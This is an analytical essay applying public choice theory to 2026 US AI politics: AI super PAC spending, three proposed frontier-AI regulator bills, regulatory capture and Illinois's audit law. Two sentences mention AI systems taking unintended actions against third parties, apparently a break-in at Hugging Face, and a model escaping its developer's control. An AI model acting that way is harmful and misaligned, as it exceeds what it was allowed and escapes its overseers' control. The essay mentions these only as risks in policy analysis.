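Published totals for this money differ because they count different things. The most common figure, $79 million, is what AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, including primaries. It comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker the writer Molly White runs for Citation Needed. According to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026), the same tracker showed $107 million in August, but that was the amount raised, of which only $55.5 million had been spent on federal races. White's *Election results* gives $112 million, which covers only the general election and includes super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency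 industry. Together the two industries spent about $250 million over the cycle, roughly $170 million of it from crypto. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total for AI alone at more than $180 million, the largest such figure. It counts what AI companies and a few rich individuals gave, whether or not it has been spent, and includes gifts to nonprofits that can keep their donors secret.

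### The race in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and co-author of the state's RAISE Act, ran in the 23 June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) puts the spending for him at $19 million because it includes other pro-safety super PACs. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, which made the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

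Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher told supporters on election night that he would not take his cues from either company "when it comes to protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment". Leading the Future spent $8.1 million to defeat Bores, but Lasher is also likely to vote for AI regulation.

The money makes more sense as a warning to other lawmakers. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports Bores's complaint that it would deter them from trying to regulate AI. A state legislator whose own campaign costs a few hundred thousand dollars might drop a bill if it carried even a 5 per cent chance of an $8 million attack. The network pays for one attack that every legislator in the country can see. Leading the Future, however, says that it supports AI regulation but that Congress should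 take the lead.

Public First's spending weakened the warning, because a bill's sponsor who fears attack can now also hope for support. Bores later said the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. Having lost, Bores had reason to emphasize the benefits, but the race did make the RAISE Act much better known than most state laws.

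### Tullock's contest

Gordon Tullock, Buchanan's co-author, published a simple model of such fights in 1980. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so a side that spends *x* against an opponent's *y* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). Neither side gets its money back.

Suppose victory is worth 100 to a group of firms and 25 to their opponents. If the firms spend *x* and their opponents spend *y*, the firms' expected gain is 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. The firms should keep spending until one more unit adds only one unit to their expected winnings, which happens when 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. For their opponents, the condition is 25*x*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if *x* = 4*y*, so each side spends in proportion to its stake. The firms therefore spend 16, their opponents spend 4, and the firms have an 80 per cent chance of winning.

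| | Firms | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning | 100 | 25 |
| Spending | 16 | 4 |
| Chance of winning | 80% | 20% |
| Expected gain after spending | 64 | 1 |

Spending in Tullock's contest depends on how much each person paying has at stake, so the 100 million households in the earlier example would spend almost nothing. The model also shows why economists regard rent-seeking as wasteful. If both sides spent half as much, each side's chance of winning would not change.

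Counting only the two networks' spending, the formula would have given Bores a 65 per cent chance of winning. A candidate with that chance loses about one time in three, so his defeat does not refute the model. A more serious problem for the model is that the race had more than two sides. Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose and did not much need any particular rival to win, while those rivals had their own money and supporters. Public First's $15 million was less than 40 per cent of all spending by outside groups.

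The formula also assumes that only money matters. Tullock relaxed this assumption by raising each side's spending to a power, *r*, before working out the shares. If *r* is 0.1, money has only a weak effect on the result. With the same stakes of 100 and 25, the firms then spend about 2.5, their opponents spend about 0.6, and the firms win only 53 per cent of the time. Self-interested donors should therefore concentrate their spending where money can change the result.

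### The general election

Both networks concentrated on the primaries, where they spent $50.7 million, more than two-fifths of it on Bores, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Sledge calculated from federal filings that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had $34 million on hand at that point but had spent only $7.4 million on the general election. It ended up spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left, Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

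The South Carolina Senate race was the exception. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres, spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, over the cycle. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the spending at nearly $4.1 million. The table combines Sataua's and White's results for this and six other races.

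| Race | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R), from American Mission and Building the Future | Democrat won |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Flint (R), from Leading the Future | Democrat won |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in the general election, from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance | Democrat won |
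| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D), from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Singer (R), from Public First | Democrat won |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Evans (R), from Public First | Democrat won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Democrat won |
| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 for Ricketts (R), from Public First | Republican beat an independent |

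Democrats won every one of these races they ran in, regardless of which network had helped. In Florida, where the two networks supported opposing candidates, Public First spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future, and its candidate lost. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and that national swing explains the results in the table much better than the networks' spending does. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but several of its own candidates also lost.

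A super PAC's win rate is also poor evidence of its power. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to CNBC. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that a similar record at Fairshake, the largest crypto network, depended on easy races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

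Spending on a candidate who is sure to win cannot change the result, so the donor must want something else, such as gratitude or a hearing later. Spending to frighten lawmakers works only while they believe the threat. Fairshake claimed credit when Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his Senate seat in 2024. In 2026 crypto groups spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, but he won. White concludes that legislators now have much less reason to fear the crypto groups, which were the model for Leading the Future.

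### When voters are paying attention

Tullock's contest leaves out voters, but Arthur Denzau and Michael Munger included them in a 1986 article on how unorganised interests get represented. They argued that a legislator demands more from an interest group in return for her help when voters know and care about the issue, because helping the group then loses her votes.

Suppose 300,000 people will vote in a House race. If the incumbent backs an industry bill, friendly groups will buy $1 million of advertising, which will win her 2,000 votes. She gains by backing the bill if no other voters have heard of it. But if 1 per cent of voters would desert her over it, she loses 3,000 votes, for a net loss of 1,000. Assuming that votes rise in proportion to spending, the industry would have to spend more than $1.5 million to leave her better off. More voters may also learn from the advertising which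 groups support her, as happened in South Carolina.

Data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, had become this kind of issue by the autumn. Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building one in their area. Sledge's interviewees thought the networks had avoided contested races because the networks realised how unpopular AI had become. This fits the model, though the networks may also have expected their money to have little effect in a general election.

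The ballot measures concern the local effects of data centres, so they should not be read as votes for AI safety laws. A data centre's neighbours face noise, higher electricity bills and the loss of open land. They are few, they have a lot at stake, and they can see the building, so Olson would expect them to organise. A ballot measure also lets them vote on the issue separately from party. In contrast, everyone shares the risk that a future model might help someone make a pathogen, and no one can see the harm until it happens. A legislator could please voters who oppose a local data centre by opposing it too, and still vote to preempt every state law on frontier AI.

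### What research finds about money and votes

Political scientists have found that campaign contributions have less influence than most people expect. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of whether contributions affect how members of Congress vote. In roughly three out of four tests, contributions had either no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected one. Party, ideology and the district's preferences explained votes far better. The paper also pointed out that companies give little. Defence contractors and their employees contributed about $11 million in the 2000 cycle, when the government bought $134 billion of military equipment. If contributions reliably bought policy, contractors should have given far more.

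Campaign donations seem to help people get meetings with senior congressional officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a liberal advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The researchers randomly chose which offices would be told that the visitors were donors and which would be told only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew that donors were coming. The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed anyone's vote. But even a legislator who never sells a vote may come to believe that donors' concerns are the important ones after hearing mostly from donors.

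In a 2018 article, Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, mail and similar campaign contact. Their best estimate was that this contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. They found that it persuaded more in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on party labels. This supports the networks' decision to spend early, and it suggests that the $4.8 million in South Carolina was unlikely to decide the race.

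This research is an imperfect guide to super PACs. Ansolabehere and his colleagues studied contributions that the law capped at a few thousand dollars per candidate, whereas a super PAC can spend $8 million against one assemblyman. The threat of such spending can also scare legislators out of introducing bills, and no data set includes the bills they never introduced.

The 2026 results cannot settle the matter either. Nobody knows how Graham or Bores would have done without the money, and donors choose races partly by how close they expect them to be. If AI money raised a candidate's chance in a close race from 50 to 55 per cent, the gain would be well worth having, but researchers would need nearly 800 close races to have a good chance of detecting it, even if they knew that the chance would otherwise have been exactly 50 per cent. The crypto and AI groups together had 16 competitive races.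 A better test of deterrence will be whether state legislators sponsor fewer frontier AI bills in 2027 than they did before the attack on Bores.

### Who pays for the safety side

A few donors overcame the safety side's collective action problem by paying for the campaign themselves, as in Olson's privileged groups. Anthropic is the largest disclosed donor among them. Its $40 million is about 0.004 per cent of its valuation, which Campaign Legal Center reports as close to $1 trillion. A policy change that raised the company's value by 0.01 per cent would add about $100 million, two and a half times what it gave.

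It is hard to find a large donor on this side with no stake in Anthropic. Amodei gave $1 million. The company's executives and staff supplied much of the money for the Public First super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who pledged $3.5 million to help Bores, has invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the biggest philanthropic funders of AI safety work, invested when the company was new. They may all care about safety more than about their shares, but a policy that hurt Anthropic would cost them all money.

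In July, Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action could use the company's two donations only for public education and policy work, and not to influence the election of any candidate. Anthropic's February announcement of the first donation had not mentioned this restriction, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the donation as election money.

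The restriction may matter less than it appears to. Suppose a group has $40 million of unrestricted money and plans to divide it equally between education and elections. A restricted gift of $20 million can pay for all the education, which leaves the whole $40 million for elections. The restriction changes the group's choices only if the gift is larger than what the group would have spent on education anyway. American tax law also forbids this type of nonprofit to make election campaigns its primary activity, so money for education may increase the amount it can lawfully spend on candidates. The restriction does keep the company's name off attack advertisements.

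Anthropic also gains an organised ally for policies it favours. In February Anthropic (2026) listed priorities that it shared with the group:

- disclosure by frontier developers;
- a federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards;
- controls on exports of AI chips;
- rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The first would require little change from Anthropic, which already publishes its safety framework, and export controls handicap its Chinese competitors. The list omitted strict liability for harm and a limit on the size of models, either of which would hurt the company much more. Anthropic could have chosen a group that already agreed with it, so this does not prove that the money shaped the list.

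Dependence on a donor can affect an organisation even if the donor never gives it instructions. With the July gift, Public First Action had raised at least $100 million, and Anthropic's share would have been about 40 per cent if nobody else had given in the meantime. A director who expects to dismiss staff if that money stops will hesitate to criticise the company. Even if she isn't cynical, when several worthwhile campaigns compete for her time, she can easily start with one that doesn't offend a major donor. The result would resemble Yandle's coalition of bootleggers and Baptists, in which one group supports a regulation for profit and the other on moral grounds, but here the moral group would also depend on the other for its budget.

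Advocates have ordinary incentives too. They need donations, and a powerful enemy helps attract them. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of Bores's defeat, and its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's spending. A group whose income depends on public alarm also has little reason to announce that a danger has shrunk. Some employees of advocacy groups may hope to work for a frontier developer one day.

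Anthropic answers that effective regulation means more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that disclosure rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models so that they don't hold back smaller firms. It adds that there were few organised efforts in support of regulation, while opponents had vast resources. The last point is persuasive, because without Public First, Bores would have had far less help against Leading the Future. The company has also moved toward supporting stricter rules. In its July statement, it called for civil penalties and for giving the government power to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

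Three-quarters of the money Public First had raised by June came from donors other than Anthropic. Not all of the safety movement defers to Anthropic either, since the Center for AI Safety organised the November statement that attacked the company. The main test of Public First's independence will come when Congress considers a provision that the group's principles favour and Anthropic opposes.

Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic as part of "Big AI", alongside OpenAI and Andreessen. It wants fuller disclosure of donors, stricter separation between super PACs and candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited spending. There is a good case for disclosure on either side's account. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. A spending limit is harder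 to judge because it would have spared Bores an $8 million attack but also stopped the few donors willing to fund a diffuse interest, while the companies kept their lobbyists in Washington.

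## Three bills for a federal AI regulator

The Congress elected in November 2026 will have to decide whether the United States should have a regulator for frontier AI. Three proposals would create one inside the Commerce Department: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would let the government block a dangerous model. Public choice theory suggests that officials with this power might block too many models because the public will blame them for an accident, or too few because the companies they supervise will win them over.

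### Voluntary testing and the export controls of June 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, already tests frontier models that developers agree to submit. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review before release. The liberal Center for American Progress points out that, by its own terms, the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In *Check Before Launch*, the centrist think tank Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which it considers too small for systematic testing.

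Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the department what legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria it had used (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, until the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress doubts that OpenAI agreed voluntarily, since the company had seen what happened to Anthropic. In August, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

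An unwritten licence suits the White House because it can hold back a model that frightens people and let another through without publishing a standard for judging either decision. Such a licence also encourages rent-seeking, because a developer that doesn't know what the tests require may gain more from winning over an official than from making its model safer.

The administration has since begun setting deadlines for the promises in the September accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

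### What the bills would do

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two co-sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It was the frontier-safety core of their 269-page June draft, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill required every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model, and large developers also had to report catastrophic risks from models they used internally. The Commerce Department would license private organisations to check the very largest. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, gives a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted 100 days could cost $100 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation.

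Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined it. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their outline the same day, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
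| Release of a new model | Government can block a dangerous one | Needs approval first | Must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Limits on the speed of development | No | No | Regulator may set them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

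The MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's informal approvals into law. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because its evaluators would test models both before internal use and before release. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which appears to cover incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face.

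The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) offers some support for the SAFE AI Act on who should do the testing. It argues that with only about five frontier labs to assess, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Schiff's own position is less settled than his bill suggests. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law to require them everywhere.

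None of the three bills can easily pass soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. A sponsor who introduces a bill in the last weeks can claim credit without forcing anyone to vote. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer called the outline a blueprint and invited criticism. Democrats will control the next Congress, but they are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and Trump has opposed federal AI legislation.

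The SAFE AI Act also postpones most of its requirements for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. A delay makes a bill easier to pass because its costs come later, and a new agency needs time to hire. But companies could spend those 18 months lobbying over the details while few voters were watching. If the bill became law in March 2027, its main requirements would begin in September 2028, shortly before an election that could replace the officials in charge. In the scenario Gan used to estimate the cost of racing, the whole race was over within 18 months.

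### Budgets and the agency's own interests

Companies may want a regulator for the reasons already described, and its officials have interests too. William Niskanen gave the best-known account of officials' interests in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that an agency head wants a larger budget because salary, prestige and power tend to grow with it. The agency is usually the only supplier of its service and knows its costs much better than the legislature does, so it can offer a large programme at a high price and refuse to discuss a smaller one.

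Suppose that *n* model evaluations a year are worth 10*n* − 0.1*n*² million dollars to Congress, and that each costs $6 million. The net gain is largest at 20 evaluations, which are worth $160 million and cost $120 million, for a gain of $40 million. At 40 evaluations, the value and the cost are both $240 million. An agency that hides its costs can offer Congress 40 evaluations or none, and Congress is no worse off accepting. If it accepts, the agency's budget is twice what it would be at 20 evaluations, and Congress gains nothing.

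Niskanen's critics reply that legislators can hold hearings, ask auditors to check costs, or pay somebody else for the service. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy also questioned whether senior officials care much about total budgets, since their salaries depend on their grade. He thought they preferred interesting work in a small unit close to power, and would gladly hand routine tasks to others. If he is right, an AI agency's officials might like the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, which leave the testing to private organisations while the agency writes policy.

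With $15 million, CAISI is far from the oversized bureau Niskanen described. His theory assumes that the legislature badly wants what the agency produces, but the benefit of another evaluation is diffuse, so few lawmakers have a strong reason to pay for it. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a release requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. A Congress that wanted credit for a strict law without its consequences could pass the law and then withhold the money for evaluators.

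### Blame for accidents and blame for delay

Officials also want to keep their jobs, which an accident threatens more than a missed opportunity does. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. Officials who approve products routinely face the same risk of blame.

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm. Society would lose 50 units if the model were approved and caused that harm, and 1 unit if a harmless model were held back. The expected loss is 0.5 from approval (1 per cent of 50) and 0.99 from refusal (99 per cent of 1), so society does better if the official approves the model. But suppose she would receive 500 units of blame for approving a model that does harm, and only 1 for blocking a harmless one. Her expected blame is then 5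 if she approves and 0.99 if she refuses, so she refuses.

If harm causes a loss of *H* and needless delay causes a loss of *D*, it makes sense to refuse when the chance of harm exceeds *D*/(*D* + *H*). This threshold varies widely with the official's situation.

| | Cost of harm | Cost of delay | Refuse if chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Official who mainly fears an accident | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
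| Same official, under heavy pressure not to delay | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| Same official, if only one accident in 100 would be traced to her | 5 | 1 | 17% |

Drug regulation is the usual evidence that regulators are too cautious. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law, though other economists attributed part of the fall to other causes. Most patients who suffered from the delays did not know that a useful drug existed. That changed in the late 1980s, when people with AIDS organised and protested outside the Food and Drug Administration, and the agency made experimental treatments available sooner.

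The parties that lose from delays to frontier AI are already organised. A developer and its investors know what a blocked release costs them, and the developer can complain directly to a president who wants America to lead in AI. Responsibility for harm may be much harder to establish, because an attacker might combine several companies' models years after an official approved one of them. The last two rows of the table are therefore more realistic for AI than the second row.

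Blame also has a limit, since an official can lose her job only once. If a catastrophe would cost society 5,000 instead of 50, she should refuse any model with more than a 0.02 per cent chance of causing it. The cautious official in the second row, who looked too strict when the cost was 50, would accept about ten times that risk.

The events of 2026 fit neither extreme well. The administration imposed its controls on Anthropic after the company announced its Mythos model's hacking abilities, but cleared GPT-5.6 within weeks. A few decisions by a White House without published standards cannot show how a permanent agency would behave. Such an agency would most likely be too lax in ordinary times and too cautious for a while after an alarming incident. If catastrophes are possible, laxity is the more serious danger.

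### Evidence that industry has captured AI policy

A regulator can be lax without being captured, since officials may be lenient out of ignorance or because they sincerely value innovation. In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore ask for more evidence of capture than a suspicious result. Someone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, in terms others can challenge, and show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and had enough influence to cause it. An industry's approval of a rule does not establish any of these points.

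Developers may prefer the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers to government inspectors, but so may a lawmaker who doubts that the Commerce Department can hire good inspectors. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that government testing protects people better and that lobbying changed the sponsors' plans. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which the industry removes some of a regulation's benefits, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation. Writers who use the risk of capture to argue against all AI laws rarely try to show that strong capture is likely, though their argument depends on it.

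In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts how AI companies influence American policy. They conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with people from government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews in which experts identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influence over which issues policymakers consider | 15 |
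| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence through researchers | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Status, or deference to the industry's standing | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, rather than the strict entry rules Stigler described. Most also thought that American AI policy did not yet reflect capture. The interviewers showed everyone a table of possible channels before asking which mattered, so the table may have influenced the counts. They record the impressions of informed outsiders and do not measure how well each channel works.

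Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2026) instead identified 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. Their list is useful to anyone guarding against influence, but it cannot show how often companies succeed, because reporters write about the attempts they notice. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) argued that companies can use technical claims about AI safety to steer governments toward voluntary standards that favour the industry. This is a serious worry for a regulator that borrows its tests from the companies. But those tests may also be the best that exist, so Carpenter and Moss would still want proof that using them harmed the public.

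The largest body of data gives the capture theory less support. Anyone may send written comments when a federal agency writes a rule or requests information. If companies know far more than everyone else, they might overwhelm the agency with technical evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests about AI. The team started with 13,698 comments and removed mass mailings and attachments under two pages long. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

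Businesses cited fewer sources than most other commenters. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Thirty-eight organisations of several kinds made 55 per cent of all self-citations, so companies were not unusual in citing their own work. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so some firms may leave the more heavily sourced arguments to their associations.

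Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of capture through comments alone, but their study measures what people sent to agencies, not what the agencies did with it. They cite research by Susan Webb Yackee and others which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, and a study of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. A company that can call a senior official does not need to support its case with citations in a public comment. Their study therefore rules out one fairly crude form of capture but does not measure influence through private channels, which worried the interviewed experts more.

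### Designing an agency that is hard to capture

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, funding independent of industry, stricter ethics rules and better access for civil society. Most of these remedies have been tried in other industries, and some conflict with one another.

An agency that cannot understand a model has to accept what the developer tells it. Ordinary US civil-service salaries are capped a little below $200,000, far less than leading developers pay their researchers. Congress has allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the bank regulators to pay more, and could do the same for AI evaluators. Higher pay would also make officials less eager to please a future employer.

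Industry fees can fund the regulator without annual votes in Congress, but they can also make it dependent on the firms. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks, was funded by their fees, and a bank that disliked it could switch to another regulator by changing its charter. Washington Mutual alone supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the office's income. The office was lenient with Washington Mutual until the bank failed in 2008, and Congress then abolished the office. An AI regulator funded equally by five frontier labs would get 20 per cent of its income from each. Lawmakers could remove most of the labs' leverage by setting the fee in the statute and giving them no other regulator to choose.

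Cooling-off periods stop officials from joining a company they supervised until a year or more after they leave government. The evidence on whether they are needed is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who went on to private law firms had mostly been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because toughness advertised their skill. A ban can also deter good candidates. If an evaluator on $190,000 could earn $1 million at a developer, a two-year ban takes away as much as $1.6 million in expected pay, and many of the best candidates will never apply. A ban limited to the companies whose models the official personally assessed would probably be the best compromise.

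Administrative procedures can help lawmakers who have no time to watch an agency, and Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that legislatures use them for this purpose. If an agency must announce its plans, take comments, give reasons and defend them in court, the people it is about to harm will find out in time and complain to their legislators. When the June export controls were imposed without such requirements, members of Congress had to write letters afterwards to learn the criteria.

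This remedy helps only those who can afford to use it. A company that the regulator refuses can hire lawyers and show a court what it lost. But when the regulator approves a dangerous model, nobody has been injured yet, and American courts seldom hear plaintiffs who cannot show a concrete injury. Judicial review will therefore push an AI agency toward approval unless the statute gives outsiders, such as state attorneys general, a right to challenge approvals too. The comments that Tran and colleagues collected suggest that universities and civil society groups would at least have evidence to offer.

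Capturing several overseers is also harder than capturing one. If a company has an even chance of winning over each of two independent agencies, it has one chance in four of winning over both. But if each of three agencies can veto a release, and each independently approves a safe model 80 per cent of the time, the model gets through only about half the time. It is better to let several bodies inspect a model and publish objections while only one decides on its release.

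Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act does best on expertise, because its evaluators would work for the government and see models inside the companies. The other two would let Commerce Department officials rely on private verifiers, whose independence depends on who pays them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act did best on outside scrutiny and on having several overseers, because state attorneys general could choose to receive reports on dangerous incidents and sue for penalties. All three bills leave room for stricter state laws, so the federal regulator would not have to be the only overseer. The MONITOR Act requires approval for each model, which produces a definite decision that people can examine but also gives the agency the most opportunities to delay a harmless model.

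The regulator's money and staff have received much less attention than its powers. When Jacobs and her co-sponsors announced the SAFE AI Act, they stressed civil penalties and emergency authority. They did not mention evaluators' pay, limits on evaluators' later employment or a protected source of funds, and neither did Hashim in comparing the three bills. These details rarely earn a politician credit, but they affect whether officials will use the regulator's powers.

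All three bills also put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. One office in the Interior Department once both collected royalties from offshore oil drilling and enforced safety on the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the department split those jobs between separate offices. A commerce secretary who promotes AI exports, and whom the president can dismiss at any time, would face the same conflict. Leaders with fixed terms, whom the president could not dismiss over a single decision, would be safer, although the Supreme Court has been sceptical of such protections.

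### The government's own interest in powerful AI

A more basic objection is that a government which wants powerful AI for itself cannot be trusted to regulate it. The defence and intelligence agencies want capable models for cyberattacks, surveillance and weapons, and they measure their capabilities against those of rival states. The game that made two companies race also applies to two governments. Officials may therefore restrain private developers while their own agencies keep racing. Evaluators inside the companies could also tell the military which unreleased abilities are worth having, and the government could keep a model from the public but use it in secret.

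The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to this argument. The Atomic Energy Commission built America's bombs and was also responsible for radiation safety. In the 1950s it falsely assured people living downwind of its Nevada tests that they were in no danger. Congress gave civilian reactors a separate regulator in 1974 but left the weapons plants largely to supervise themselves. Those plants produced some of the worst contamination in the country, which taxpayers are still paying to clean up.

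AI already shows signs of a similar conflict. The Center for American Progress argues that the government acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate the terms of supplying AI for classified systems, and that OpenAI signed its own contract the next day. The Center thinks OpenAI had both this episode and the export controls in mind when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. A regulator with the power to block releases could use it to punish a company for refusing military work and claim the decision was about safety.

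The best reply is that the government already has this power. The Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models without any of the three bills, under rules that members of Congress could not identify. A statute with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make such punishment harder to disguise. Without a regulator, the military would still want powerful models and could still buy them, and nobody outside the companies would have the authority to stop a dangerous one. Officials also have some selfish reason to prevent a catastrophe, since a model that escapes its developer's control would threaten them too.

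This reply is convincing for models that companies develop and sell, but much less so for models the government commissions for itself. Civilian evaluators in the Commerce Department could not easily overrule the Pentagon, even if the law supported them. Congress could give a separate, security-cleared inspector access to military models and require regular reports to its intelligence committees. But members of those committees would get little public credit for classified oversight, and many want the same military advantage.

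## Independent audits in Illinois and the problem of who pays the auditor

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require the largest AI developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. Lawmakers want audits because they do not fully trust companies to report on themselves, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to agree with the company. A field experiment with polluting factories in India measured the damage from this conflict of interest and tested a remedy.

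### What the law requires

The duty covers the same large developers that must publish safety frameworks. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework, made the required reports and avoided misleading the public, and also assesses its internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. However, the developer writes the framework, so an auditor who thinks it far too weak must still report compliance if the developer followed it.

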